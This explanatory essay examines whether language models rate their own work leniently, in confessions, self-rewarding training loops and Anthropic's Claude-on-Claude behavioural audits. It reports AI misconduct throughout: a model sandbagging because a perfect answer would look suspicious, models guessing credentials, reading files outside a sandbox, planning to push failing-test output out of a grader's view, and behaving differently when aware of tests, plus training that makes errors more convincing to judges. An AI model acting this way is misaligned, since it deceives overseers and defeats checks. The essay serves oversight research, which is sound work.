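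Training can probably make a model better at predicting and describing itself, and sometimes better at it than a very different model. There is much less evidence that it learns anything about itself that a similar or stronger model could not. None of these studies tested the most useful case for an audit, in which a model did something wrong for a reason that doesn't appear in its transcript.

### Confessions and lenient self-ratings

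A model can use its earlier calculations directly only if it confesses in the original conversation. Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own work leniently in this layout, where the work appears in a previous turn. A fresh context reduces that leniency, but the model then has only the text it is given.

In an online discussion of the self-attribution results, a researcher working on confessions asked whether models go easier on themselves than on other models. The researcher was most interested in the previous-turn layout because confessions use it. Khullar replied with the grid in which models judged one another's patches. The researcher took this as a clear yes and found it somewhat surprising, though the prompt's mention of another author may account for part of the difference.

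OpenAI tested confessions on the model's own answers and in the layout it would use in practice, so the 4.4% already includes any faults the model missed out of leniency. The grid therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI's results are too optimistic. But the 4.4% doesn't show how many of those missed faults the same model would have caught in a fresh context.

Confessions might also be less prone to leniency than the ratings in the patch experiment. To write a confession, a model has to go through the instructions one at a time and give evidence, while a judge that gives a patch a single score can be vague about its reasons. Jin and colleagues' work on medical images suggests that narrower questions can help a model catch its own errors. But a confession still depends on how the model reads its own answer, and the model could be lenient in each of those smaller judgements.

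Nobody has yet shown that honesty training overcomes this bias. Better confessions after training are not enough evidence, because a model could become more thorough in every context and remain just as lenient towards work in its own turn. Suppose a model misses 20% of its faults in the original conversation and 12% in a fresh context. If training lowers these rates to 10% and 2%, the confessions are much better, but the gap is still 8 percentage points.

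A proper test would check whether confession training shrinks this gap. It should include faults that the model knows about and has a reason to hide, since the separate reward is supposed to bring those out. Barak and colleagues proposed a related test, comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's. That would help show whether privileged access makes up for any leniency, though a difference could also arise if one model's faults are easier to spot.

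## Training on a model's judgement of its own answers

In confession training, a separate model decides how much reward each confession earns. Developers can also have a model judge its own answers and then train it on the verdicts. Leniency does more harm in this case, because when the model approves a bad answer, training also makes its next version more likely to write similar ones.

A model writes several answers to the same request, and a judge with the same weights scores, compares or rewrites them. The developer then trains the model to write more like the answers the judge preferred, and may repeat the process with the new version.

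### From Constitutional AI to self-rewarding models

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a loop of this kind to make an Anthropic chatbot less harmful. They started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to provoke harmful replies. In one example, the user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommended an app. In the same conversation, the researchers asked the model to identify what was harmful, unethical or illegal about its last reply, and then to rewrite the reply. They repeated this with principles drawn at random from a short list, the "constitution", and trained a model on the final rewrites.

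In a second stage, that model wrote pairs of replies, and a language model chose the better reply in each pair according to a written principle. The researchers combined these choices with human judgements of helpfulness to train a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. Nobody labelled any reply as harmful, yet crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels.

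The critiques in the first stage came right after the model's own reply, and Khullar and colleagues later found lenient ratings in that layout. But the request told the model to list harms, which assumes there are some and so leaves less room for leniency than asking for a score.

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model score its own answers. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of judging. For each new request, the model wrote four answers and scored each one three times, from 0 to 5, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged the three scores and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discarding pairs with equal scores. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to make the higher-scoring answer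 in each pair more likely relative to the other.

Two rounds of this training raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.94% to 20.44%, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since the final judge was a different model, the model's leniency towards its own answers can't explain the gain, although both judges may have favoured the same style. The model also became better at judging, but it did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, where a good-looking answer is most likely to be wrong.

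Variants of both methods are still in use. According to Fortune (2026), Claude critiques and revises its own responses against Anthropic's constitution during training. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes SSR-Zero, a system in which one model alternates between translating text and judging translations. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a model makes several attempts at each question about a sound recording, and a copy of the model compares the attempts.

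Other developers use a close relative of the model as the judge. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers made a judge by further training an earlier version of the model on selected examples of better and worse answers. They used this judge for tasks without checkable answers, and rule-based checkers for logic and code.

### When leniency cancels out

A judge's preference for its own work over other models' work matters less in these loops than one might expect, because every candidate is its own. Many current systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards each answer according to how it compares with the model's other answers to the same request:

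advantage = answer's score − average score in the group

The standard version also divides each answer's advantage, its score minus the average, by the spread of the scores. Before that division, two answers that score 8 and 4 have an average of 6 and advantages of +2 and −2. If the judge adds two points to both out of favouritism, they score 10 and 6, the average is 8, and the advantages are still +2 and −2, so the constant bonus has no effect on what the model learns. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) applies similar reasoning to measurement: a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant throughout training, so it can't create a growing gap between that judge and a stronger one.

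This works only if the bonus is constant. If the scale stops at 10, answers that deserve 9 and 10 both score 10, and the model can't learn which is better. The bonus also matters if the developer keeps every answer above a pass mark instead of comparing answers. A preference for predictable text doesn't cancel, since some of a model's own answers are more predictable to it than others.

As the patch experiment showed, judges can inflate scores mainly for bad work. In an invented example, a right answer deserves 8 and a wrong one deserves 4. The judge gives them 8.5 and 7 on average, but each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 2 × √2, or about 2.8.

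| Bonus | Average score, right answer | Average score, wrong answer | Wrong answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 | 8% |
| 2 points for both | 10 | 6 | 8% |
| 0.5 for right, 3 for wrong | 8.5 | 7 | 30% |

With the uneven bonus, about 30% of the pairs train the model to prefer the wrong answer. The rest are correct, so the model would probably still improve, but more slowly. Averaging three scores per answer, as Yuan and colleagues did, would cut the 30% to about 18% if the random errors are independent.

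Averaging several scores makes the ranking less accurate when the bonus is large enough to put the wrong answer ahead on average. Suppose the wrong answer is unusually convincing and gets a bonus of 5, so that it averages 9 while the right answer averages 8.5. The wrong answer then ranks first 57% of the time when each answer is scored once, and 62% of the time when three scores are averaged. Most training pairs therefore mark the wrong answer as better, and the model learns to produce the kind of answer its judge overrates.

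### How overrating grows over repeated rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how far models overrated their own work as they repeatedly revised it. The models translated sentences, criticised their translations and rewrote them, keeping a new version only if they scored it higher than the old one. Scores ranged from −25 to 0, with 0 for a perfect translation. The bias was the average score a model gave its translations minus their true average score.

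For 50 translations from Yoruba into English, a graduate student supplied the true scores before the first revision and after the tenth:

| Model | Bias before revising | Bias after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The translations had not measurably improved, although they scored higher on an automatic measure of fluency. One sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as four rats without diabetes that had developed diabetes, and the student and GPT-4 both scored this −11. After two revisions, the translation read more smoothly and still had the same errors. The student gave it −11 again, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0.

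Some of this growth would occur even with an unbiased judge. Keeping a revision whenever it scores higher favors revisions whose scores are too high by chance, and these errors accumulate. The same applies to another test, in which models wrote between 1 and 32 translations of a sentence and picked the best. Llama 2 7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. If 32 candidates were equally good and a fair judge's scores varied with a standard deviation of 2, the judge would overrate the winner by about 4 points on average. Random variation could explain part of Llama's increase, but probably not all 12 points unless its scores were very erratic.

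These tests did not change the models' weights. Xu and colleagues predicted that training on the selected answers would make the bias worse, but they did not do the training.

### Training that makes errors more convincing

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgements of its answers. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems, judged which were correct, and learned through DPO to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. Zhou kept an answer key that neither the model nor the judge ever saw.

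On 1,319 new problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted. Most were neatly presented solutions with bad arithmetic, and they weren't longer or more elaborate than before.

Zhou then gave the answers from before and after training to other judges, which had played no part in it:

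| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |

Every judge became easier to fool, including Llama and Gemma, so a judge's favouritism towards its own family can't be the main cause. Qwen seems to have learned to make errors that look right to language models in general. Using several judges didn't solve the problem either. When Zhou rewarded only answers that judges from all three families accepted, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%.

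The low accuracy was deliberate. Zhou had the model answer in a compact format with its reasoning mode off, so that it would make many mistakes. This matters because of a simple limit. If *a* is the share of answers that are right:

acceptance rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × share of wrong answers accepted − *a* × share of right answers rejected

The gap can never exceed 1 − *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy, so a judge can overstate the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time by at most 5 points. When the model could reason before answering, the gap after training was only about 9 to 13 points, and on a set of factual questions it disappeared. High benchmark accuracy may offer little protection in practice, though, because developers have most to gain from training on problems that a model still often gets wrong.

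Zhou repeated the training five times with Gemma 3 12B as both author and judge, and the acceptance rate rose significantly in three of those runs.

Making the judge solve the problem first helped most. Qwen3-4B accepted 72% of the wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer but could start from the one it was given, and 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two. When a version of this method was used as the reward, with the candidate answer hidden until the judge had solved the problem, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers during training. The model's accuracy stayed roughly the same.

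The remedy would probably work less well in an ordinary self-audit than it did in these experiments. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as an author, presumably because only the judge could work through them properly. In an ordinary self-audit, the author and judge have the same chance to think, so they are more likely to share errors. Zhou found signs of this in programming. When Qwen3-1.7B chose the best of 16 programs it had written, its acceptance rate for the chosen programs was 59 percentage points higher than their true pass rate. Making it write its own solution first increased the gap to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. When the larger Qwen3-8B judged the same programs, writing its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

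### Rewards from agreement or confidence

Some training loops score a model's answers by comparing them with each other, without a judge reading them. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model solves a problem several times, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. Each attempt earns 1 point if it reached that answer and 0 if it didn't.

This kind of training works well when the model's most common answer is right. A model that gets a problem right 60% of the time can learn to get it right nearly always. But if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, the same training pushes it towards the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that the model ends up giving its initially most likely answer every time, whether or not that answer is right.

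A model can also learn to agree with itself without answering correctly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 training steps on science problems, answered "0" to questions about a sugar solution and a spinning wheel. It earned full reward because all its attempts agreed. In both cases, its reasoning had reached the correct answer, but it then replaced that answer with 0.

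A model's confidence in its own answers can also serve as the reward. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses loops in which the reward is the log probability the model assigns to its own answer. This directly rewards the model for giving answers it finds familiar. Such training can still help on problems where the model's confidence is a good guide to the truth. In *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, a model trained on a measure of its own confidence performed as well on mathematics benchmarks as one trained on correct answers.

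Researchers don't yet agree on when such training succeeds, according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026). *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that majority voting led to a sharp decline in all three models tested. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied loops in which the model also writes the questions. They found that a growing share of these questions were invalid as the rounds went on, and that keeping only questions on which the model's answers agreed raised the proportion of invalid ones.

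### A small model that set its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, October 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on its own ratings of its answers, without giving it any criteria for those ratings. The model answered each of 2,400 prompts 16 times. Most of the prompts were about the model itself, AI risk or moral dilemmas. After each answer, a follow-up message asked the model to choose a reward from 0 to 9, and that number became the answer's reward in GRPO. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so the training did not directly encourage high ratings.

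In half of the 60 training runs, the follow-up told the model that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself, then asked what reward it wanted. In the other half, the follow-up only asked what reward the model would give its response. All runs started from the same weights and used the same prompts in the same order.

The trained models behaved very differently from one another. Some claimed human-like feelings, some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one became a Party loyalist, and one produced hyphenated nonsense. Another praised its own answers with the line "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10". The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained ones gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to "Guardian Angel of China". Each model was still fairly consistent across different questions.

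The way GRPO handles ratings may explain some of this divergence. Qwen already rated itself highly before training. In a test of the plainer follow-up, 42 of the 71 replies that named a single number gave a 9. If all 16 answers get a 9, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one gets an 8, standard GRPO treats it as far below average because the other scores are so close together. A few chance differences in the ratings could therefore set the direction of a run, and later rounds would build on them. Zhong did not test this explanation.

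Zhong calls the work "mostly a toy project" and did not test most of the design choices separately. Many trained models that claimed to be conscious also answered yes to almost any question, so those claims are weak evidence of what the models had learned about themselves. Zhong also did not compare the results with those from a different model as judge. An outside judge with no criteria might have produced just as much variety, so the results are better evidence of the danger of judging without criteria than of the danger of judging oneself.

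### What an outside anchor adds

One reply to these failures is that developers rarely rely on a model's opinion alone. A test suite, a proof checker or an answer key can supply information that the model's own judgement lacks. Zhou ran the same training with the answer key as the reward. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by about 3 points instead of staying flat. The improvement was small, but the comparison shows that the self-judged reward, not the training method, caused the inflation.

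Self-judgement can still be useful alongside an anchor. *AudioRSI* combines the two:

total reward = reward for a correct answer + *α* × share of comparisons won

The number *α* sets how much the model's own judgement counts. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and *α* is 0.5. A wrong answer that wins every comparison gets 0.5 points, while a correct answer that loses every comparison still gets 1, so the model's judgement can't put a wrong answer ahead of a correct one. It only ranks correct answers by the quality of their reasoning, which the answer key can't do. If *α* were 2, the wrong answer would get 2 points and beat the correct answer's 1.

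Keeping *α* small doesn't help when every attempt at a problem is wrong. The reward for correctness is then 0 for the whole group and cancels out, as a constant bonus would, so only the model's self-judgement determines which attempts are reinforced. The model could learn to write convincing errors on the hardest problems while improving on the rest. A developer could avoid this by skipping groups with no correct attempts.

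Researchers can also use an anchor to train the judging. The model in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) criticises each step of its reasoning as it goes. Rewarding only the answer and format barely improved these critiques. When the researchers added a reward for the critiques, the share of faulty steps that the model caught rose from 32% to 57%. GPT-5-mini decided which steps were faulty, and in a check it agreed with known answers about 90% of the time. The researchers also used the critiques as an additional reward for the reasoning, but found no reliable gain.

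A judge that stays the same while the author model improves is easier to exploit. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025), the author model exploited a fixed judge once the problems became unlike any the judge had learned to score. Training the judge along with the author greatly reduced this. Rule-based checks also help, because flattering language doesn't affect their scores. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learning to predict what software would display started adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised its scores from a judge model. The researchers based part of the reward on fixed rules to counteract this.

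Rigid rules can fail too, by rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected form. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports that checking science and maths answers with a model gave results 2.0% better on average than using a standard rule-based checker. Those model checkers were part of a task-specific verification system, so their success isn't evidence that a model can do without such a system.

More detailed outside feedback can help a model that has failed to improve by itself. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 feedback from a program that had access to a reference translation. The feedback identified where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. Within two revisions, GPT-4's sentence about the diabetic mice rose from −11 to −1 by the student's scoring. GPT-4 could already write a nearly correct translation, and needed only an accurate description of its errors.

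Written principles constrain a model's judgement less than a test does, because the model still has to decide whether an answer satisfies them. But they give every answer the same standard, which Zhong's model lacked, and people can read and change them. Constitutional AI also used people's judgements of helpfulness in the reward and had crowdworkers evaluate the finished models. Yuan and colleagues likewise used human rankings to choose the examples from which their model first learned to judge.

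## Claude models as auditors of Claude transcripts

Anthropic uses Claude models to test new Claude models before releasing them. It reports the results in system cards, long documents on each model's abilities and risks. Much of the safety evidence comes from an automated behavioural audit, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour from the new model and a judge scores what happened. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a recent version, from September. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.)

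The investigator, the model that does the provoking, starts from a short description of a scenario, such as a user planning a fraud. It writes the user's messages, and either invents the results of the new model's tool calls or connects the model to an isolated computer. It can go back and try a different approach. The judge then reads the transcripts and scores the new model out of 10 on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios.

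For Mythos 5.1, the investigators were Claude Mythos 5 and a variant of it with less training to refuse harmful requests. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Across the whole alignment assessment, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts, and people reviewed hundreds of them.

Mythos 5 auditing Mythos 5.1 isn't strictly a self-audit, because the two models have different weights. But Anthropic also compared Mythos 5.1 with earlier models, including Mythos 5. If the same judge scored all of them, as a fair comparison would require, Mythos 5 graded its own transcripts. Mythos 5 scored worse for overall misaligned behaviour than Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5, which makes strong favouritism less likely, though an impartial judge might have scored it worse still.

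Claude models also help decide which transcripts people read. Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for sandbagging in 1,000 transcripts from tests of dangerous abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each transcript from 0 to 10, and a researcher read the twenty that scored above 1 for sandbagging or above 3 for anything concerning. In one, Mythos Preview had found the answers to a task and then deliberately submitted a less accurate solution, because a perfect one would look suspicious. If Sonnet 4.6 had graded slightly more leniently, the researcher might not have read that transcript.

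### A test with true and false labels

Anthropic is concerned that a judge might recognise the model it is scoring as itself, or as another Claude model with similar habits, and score it too generously. Anthropic describes this as a risk of intentional or accidental collusion.

To measure it, Anthropic had Claude models judge synthetic transcripts of an agent at work. In some of them, the agent did something unacceptable, such as giving itself more permissions or misleading the user. The judge scored how safe the agent's behaviour was. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model, so Anthropic could calculate:

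bias = average score with the "Claude" label − average score for the same transcripts with the other label

If a judge gives a transcript a 4 when it is labeled as written by Claude and a 3 when it is labeled as written by another company's model, the bias for that transcript is 1 point. A judge that ignores the label has a bias of zero.

In the April version of the test, all the transcripts came from a Haiku-class model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which was not one of the judges. Anthropic designed the test this way so that it would not also measure whether a judge could recognise its own transcripts without a label.

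Anthropic used four variants of the test, and in some of them the system prompt reminded the judge that it was Claude. These are the results from the April and September cards:

| Judge | Reported in | Bias towards transcripts labelled "Claude" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | April 2026 | Measurable, especially with the reminder |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April 2026 | Noticeable in three of the four variants |
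| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | April 2026 | Under 0.2 points out of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | Under 0.1 points, not statistically significant |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.1 points, described as clear |

The effect of the reminder fits Lehr and colleagues' finding that a line in the system prompt can change which company's model a judge favours.

Anthropic had already tested for this bias in the system card for Opus 4.6, and it later found that Opus 4.7 tended to favour "Claude" transcripts. The KAIST label experiment, which used creative choices instead of agent transcripts, also found that Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. These results show no steady trend, and newer models don't seem to be reliably free of the problem.

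### How much a tenth of a point matters

A bias of 0.1 points is small, as Anthropic says. "Clear" must mean that the bias is unlikely to be due to chance, since Anthropic described the bias of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as very marginal even though it may have been larger.

However, very different scoring patterns can produce the same average bias. If judges give whole-number scores, a bias of 0.1 could mean that one transcript in ten gains one point, which would hardly affect an audit. It could also mean that one in fifty gains five points, in which case a judge occasionally excuses something serious because the transcript is labeled as Claude's. Reporting how often the label moves a transcript across the threshold for human review would help distinguish these cases.

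The figures in the two cards may not be comparable either. In April, only some of the transcripts contained unacceptable actions, while the September card describes a test on transcripts that exhibit unacceptable behaviour. A transcript with nothing wrong in it probably scores near the top already, so bias can't raise its score much. If half the transcripts had nothing wrong in them and the bias on the rest was 0.2 points, the average bias would be about 0.1.

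Anthropic uses the audit scores mainly to compare models with one another, because the absolute values depend heavily on which scenarios it chose. As in the training loops described earlier, a constant bonus for Claude models cancels out when only Claude models are compared. The bonus would matter in a comparison with another company's model, or when a score threshold determines whether a person reads a transcript. It also wouldn't cancel out if the judge were more lenient towards the Claude models most like itself.

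### What the label test leaves out

The September card calls this effect "self-recognition bias", but the prompt names the author, so the judge doesn't have to recognise anything. The test varies only that label, not the other factors that can make a judge lenient. A judge that recognised Claude's habits without being told, and scored them generously, would do so under both labels and could still have a measured bias of zero.

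The same is true of a judge that shares the values of the model it is scoring. Suppose an agent deletes an old file without asking, and people would give this 4 out of 10 for safety. A Claude judge that doesn't penalize this might give it 8 under either label. Its measured bias would then be zero, even though its score is four points too high.

Anthropic raises this problem in the Mythos Preview card, though about another test. Opus 4.6 scored how well several models followed Claude's constitution, using about 1,000 transcripts per model and 15 dimensions. Anthropic warned that a model might score well because it reasons like its grader, rather than because it follows the constitution better. It also cited the label test in the Opus 4.6 card as a reason to think the grader's biases didn't affect the result much. That test helps rule out favouritism based on a name, but it is weak evidence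 against bias from shared reasoning.

Some of the tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic discovered this by manual review, then gave its models similar tasks outside training. Every Claude model it tested looked for or guessed credentials in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20% of trials. Anthropic noted that the models it used as classifiers often could not tell whether an action of this general kind should count as cheating.

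Nothing in the card shows that Claude judges excused the guessing because they would have done the same. But if all Claude models share a habit, a Claude judge may well consider it normal, and changing the author label would not reveal this.

Anthropic had missed the faulty tasks partly because it checked them with older, less capable models, which could not find some of the loopholes that newer models exploited. A behavioural audit can have a similar weakness, because the judge is often older than the model it scores. More computation may partly compensate, since Anthropic found that weaker models caught more of the loopholes when given much more time and better instructions.

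Using several models can also help, depending on which role in the audit they fill. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports results from two investigators, Mythos Preview and a variant of Opus 4.7 with fewer safeguards. The two generally agreed, and choosing one over the other would never have reversed a significant difference between two models. This suggests that the results don't depend much on the choice of investigator, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of shared values, because both investigators were Claude models and the judge's standards affect the score more.

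### When the model reports on its own session

The Opus 4.8 card also includes a test that is closer to an ordinary self-audit. Anthropic took partly failed coding sessions and inserted them into the conversation as the model's own work. Some ended with failing tests, others with missing features or design decisions that the user had not approved. In a new message, Anthropic then asked the model to summarise what it had done, without asking whether anything had gone wrong. Sometimes the message also included a comment that it looked like a great job.

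Opus 4.8 failed to mention the important problems in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. So a model can report faults in work that appears in its own turn, even when the user seems pleased.

The result may not hold for sessions the model wrote itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the inserted transcripts were off-policy and shorter than many of the sessions where the problem occurs. Khullar and colleagues found that off-policy tests can miss much of a judge's leniency towards its own code. Anthropic's test also has no fresh-context version, so it can't show how much the position of the work affected the summaries.

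A model could also mislead an impartial judge by controlling what the judge sees in the transcript. During internal use, Opus 4.8 worked under an automatic grader that read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and blocked it from finishing while tests were failing. Opus 4.8 read the grader's code, decided that the grader was wrong, and planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic caught this through monitoring and describes such attempts as very rare.

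### Claude's review of the assessment

Anthropic had a Claude model review the alignment sections of both the Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.1 cards before publication, and printed its opinion. The reviewer received a near-final draft and access to many of the company's internal Slack channels, where employees had discussed the tests. It could also direct other agents to examine particular points. Anthropic asked it whether the draft misrepresented anything important, left out serious concerns or fell short in some other way. Anthropic calls the review "an experimental source of additional assurance".

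Mythos Preview reviewed the Opus 4.8 card. It found the draft broadly accurate and candid, with no false statements, but criticised three things:

- Anthropic had concluded that the model's speculation about graders didn't affect its outward behaviour. No test had looked specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves a certain way during training because of how training will reward it.
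- The draft discussed a habit of stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle, but didn't clearly connect it with evidence from the model's activations that it knew it was taking a shortcut.
- One claim about late training needed confirmation that someone had checked the released version of the model.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming.

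Mythos 5 reviewed the draft card for its successor, Mythos 5.1. The numbers it checked matched the underlying data, but it objected to what the draft left out. The draft described an incident in which the model had read files outside its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. Anthropic had internally grouped this incident with two others, which the draft included only in broader totals. The draft also omitted a borderline audit result on sensitive content and some of the audit's known blind spots.

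Anthropic replied that it needed permission from outside partners to describe the two incidents, and that neither was as concerning as the one it had reported. It had left out the borderline result because the difference could have been due to chance. The omitted blind spots mainly concerned behaviour too rare to measure well with any practical number of investigations.

These criticisms are specific, and readers would probably not have learned of the two other incidents without them, so the reviews are more than a formality. A reviewer can check whether the published account matches what people at Anthropic knew and wrote down, but can't find a problem that every internal test missed, or one that employees discussed only in channels the reviewer could not read.

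The reviewer is also not independent of the audit. Although Mythos 5 was, as it pointed out, a different model from the one the card evaluated, it had served as an investigator and as the judge in the behavioural audit. It was therefore reviewing an assessment based partly on its own verdicts. If Mythos 5 tends to classify some kind of misconduct as acceptable, it could miss that misconduct as judge and then fail to flag its absence from the draft. For Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview was similarly both the reviewer and one of the investigators.

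A model can also be too consistent with its earlier opinions. When Anthropic first asked Mythos Preview to review the Opus 4.8 draft, the model found material about its previous review, for the Opus 4.7 card, and wrote a very similar one instead of starting from scratch. Anthropic then told the model where to expect discussion of earlier reviews and instructed it to avoid that material. Kumaran and colleagues similarly found that a model changes its answer less often when it can see its previous one. In Anthropic's case, though, the earlier opinion was in the company's records, not in the model's own turn.

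Two favourable reviews don't show how often a reviewer would miss a serious misrepresentation. Anthropic could estimate this by planting errors in copies of a draft, such as a reversed result or a missing incident, and counting how many the reviewer misses. This would be especially useful if Anthropic relies on such reviews elsewhere. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* also contains a section for Claude's review.

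### Checks and criticism from outside

External testers have found problems that the internal tests missed. An outside partner discovered the sandbox incident while running thousands of trials of an evaluation. In one trial, the model exploited a flaw to read files it should not have had access to. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing, which the partner had missed at first. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators caught this incident and several cybersecurity incidents, and says these incidents have made it more interested in what its own evaluations can't detect.

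Those failures don't show that the judges were lenient. Anthropic lists other weaknesses in the audit, including unrealistic scenarios and few very long or multi-agent tasks. These weaknesses can keep a behaviour from appearing in the transcripts at all, in which case a different judge couldn't detect it either.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes another outside criticism, about models that realise they are being tested. It examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. An investigator had looked at the model's internal activations during the audit, and a judge had scored how strongly they suggested awareness of a test. The judge concluded that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

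The complaint is that the card gives little indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed behaviour. This is a serious gap for an audit because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, even a perfectly fair judge will give it a score too favourable to predict its ordinary behaviour. The model could also behave worse if it decides that its actions can't hurt anyone in a fake environment. However, the 43% figure also comes from a model judge, so an error in its reading of the activations would change the figure.

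A judge might also behave differently in the label experiment if it suspects a test. It could notice that the transcripts are synthetic, guess why the prompt names an author, and take care to be fair. Whether Claude judges do this is unknown, but the possibility is a reason to run the comparison on real audit transcripts as well.

Like Anthropic, the developer of *Step 3.5 Flash* disclosed in its report that it used closely related judges. Such disclosure tells readers who the judge is. A label test also measures one possible bias, but a panel of judges from different model families, like the one Pombal and colleagues used, would be a better check on shared values. These judges would still share some errors with Claude, but if they regularly scored Claude's transcripts lower than Claude judges did, people would know which transcripts to read first.
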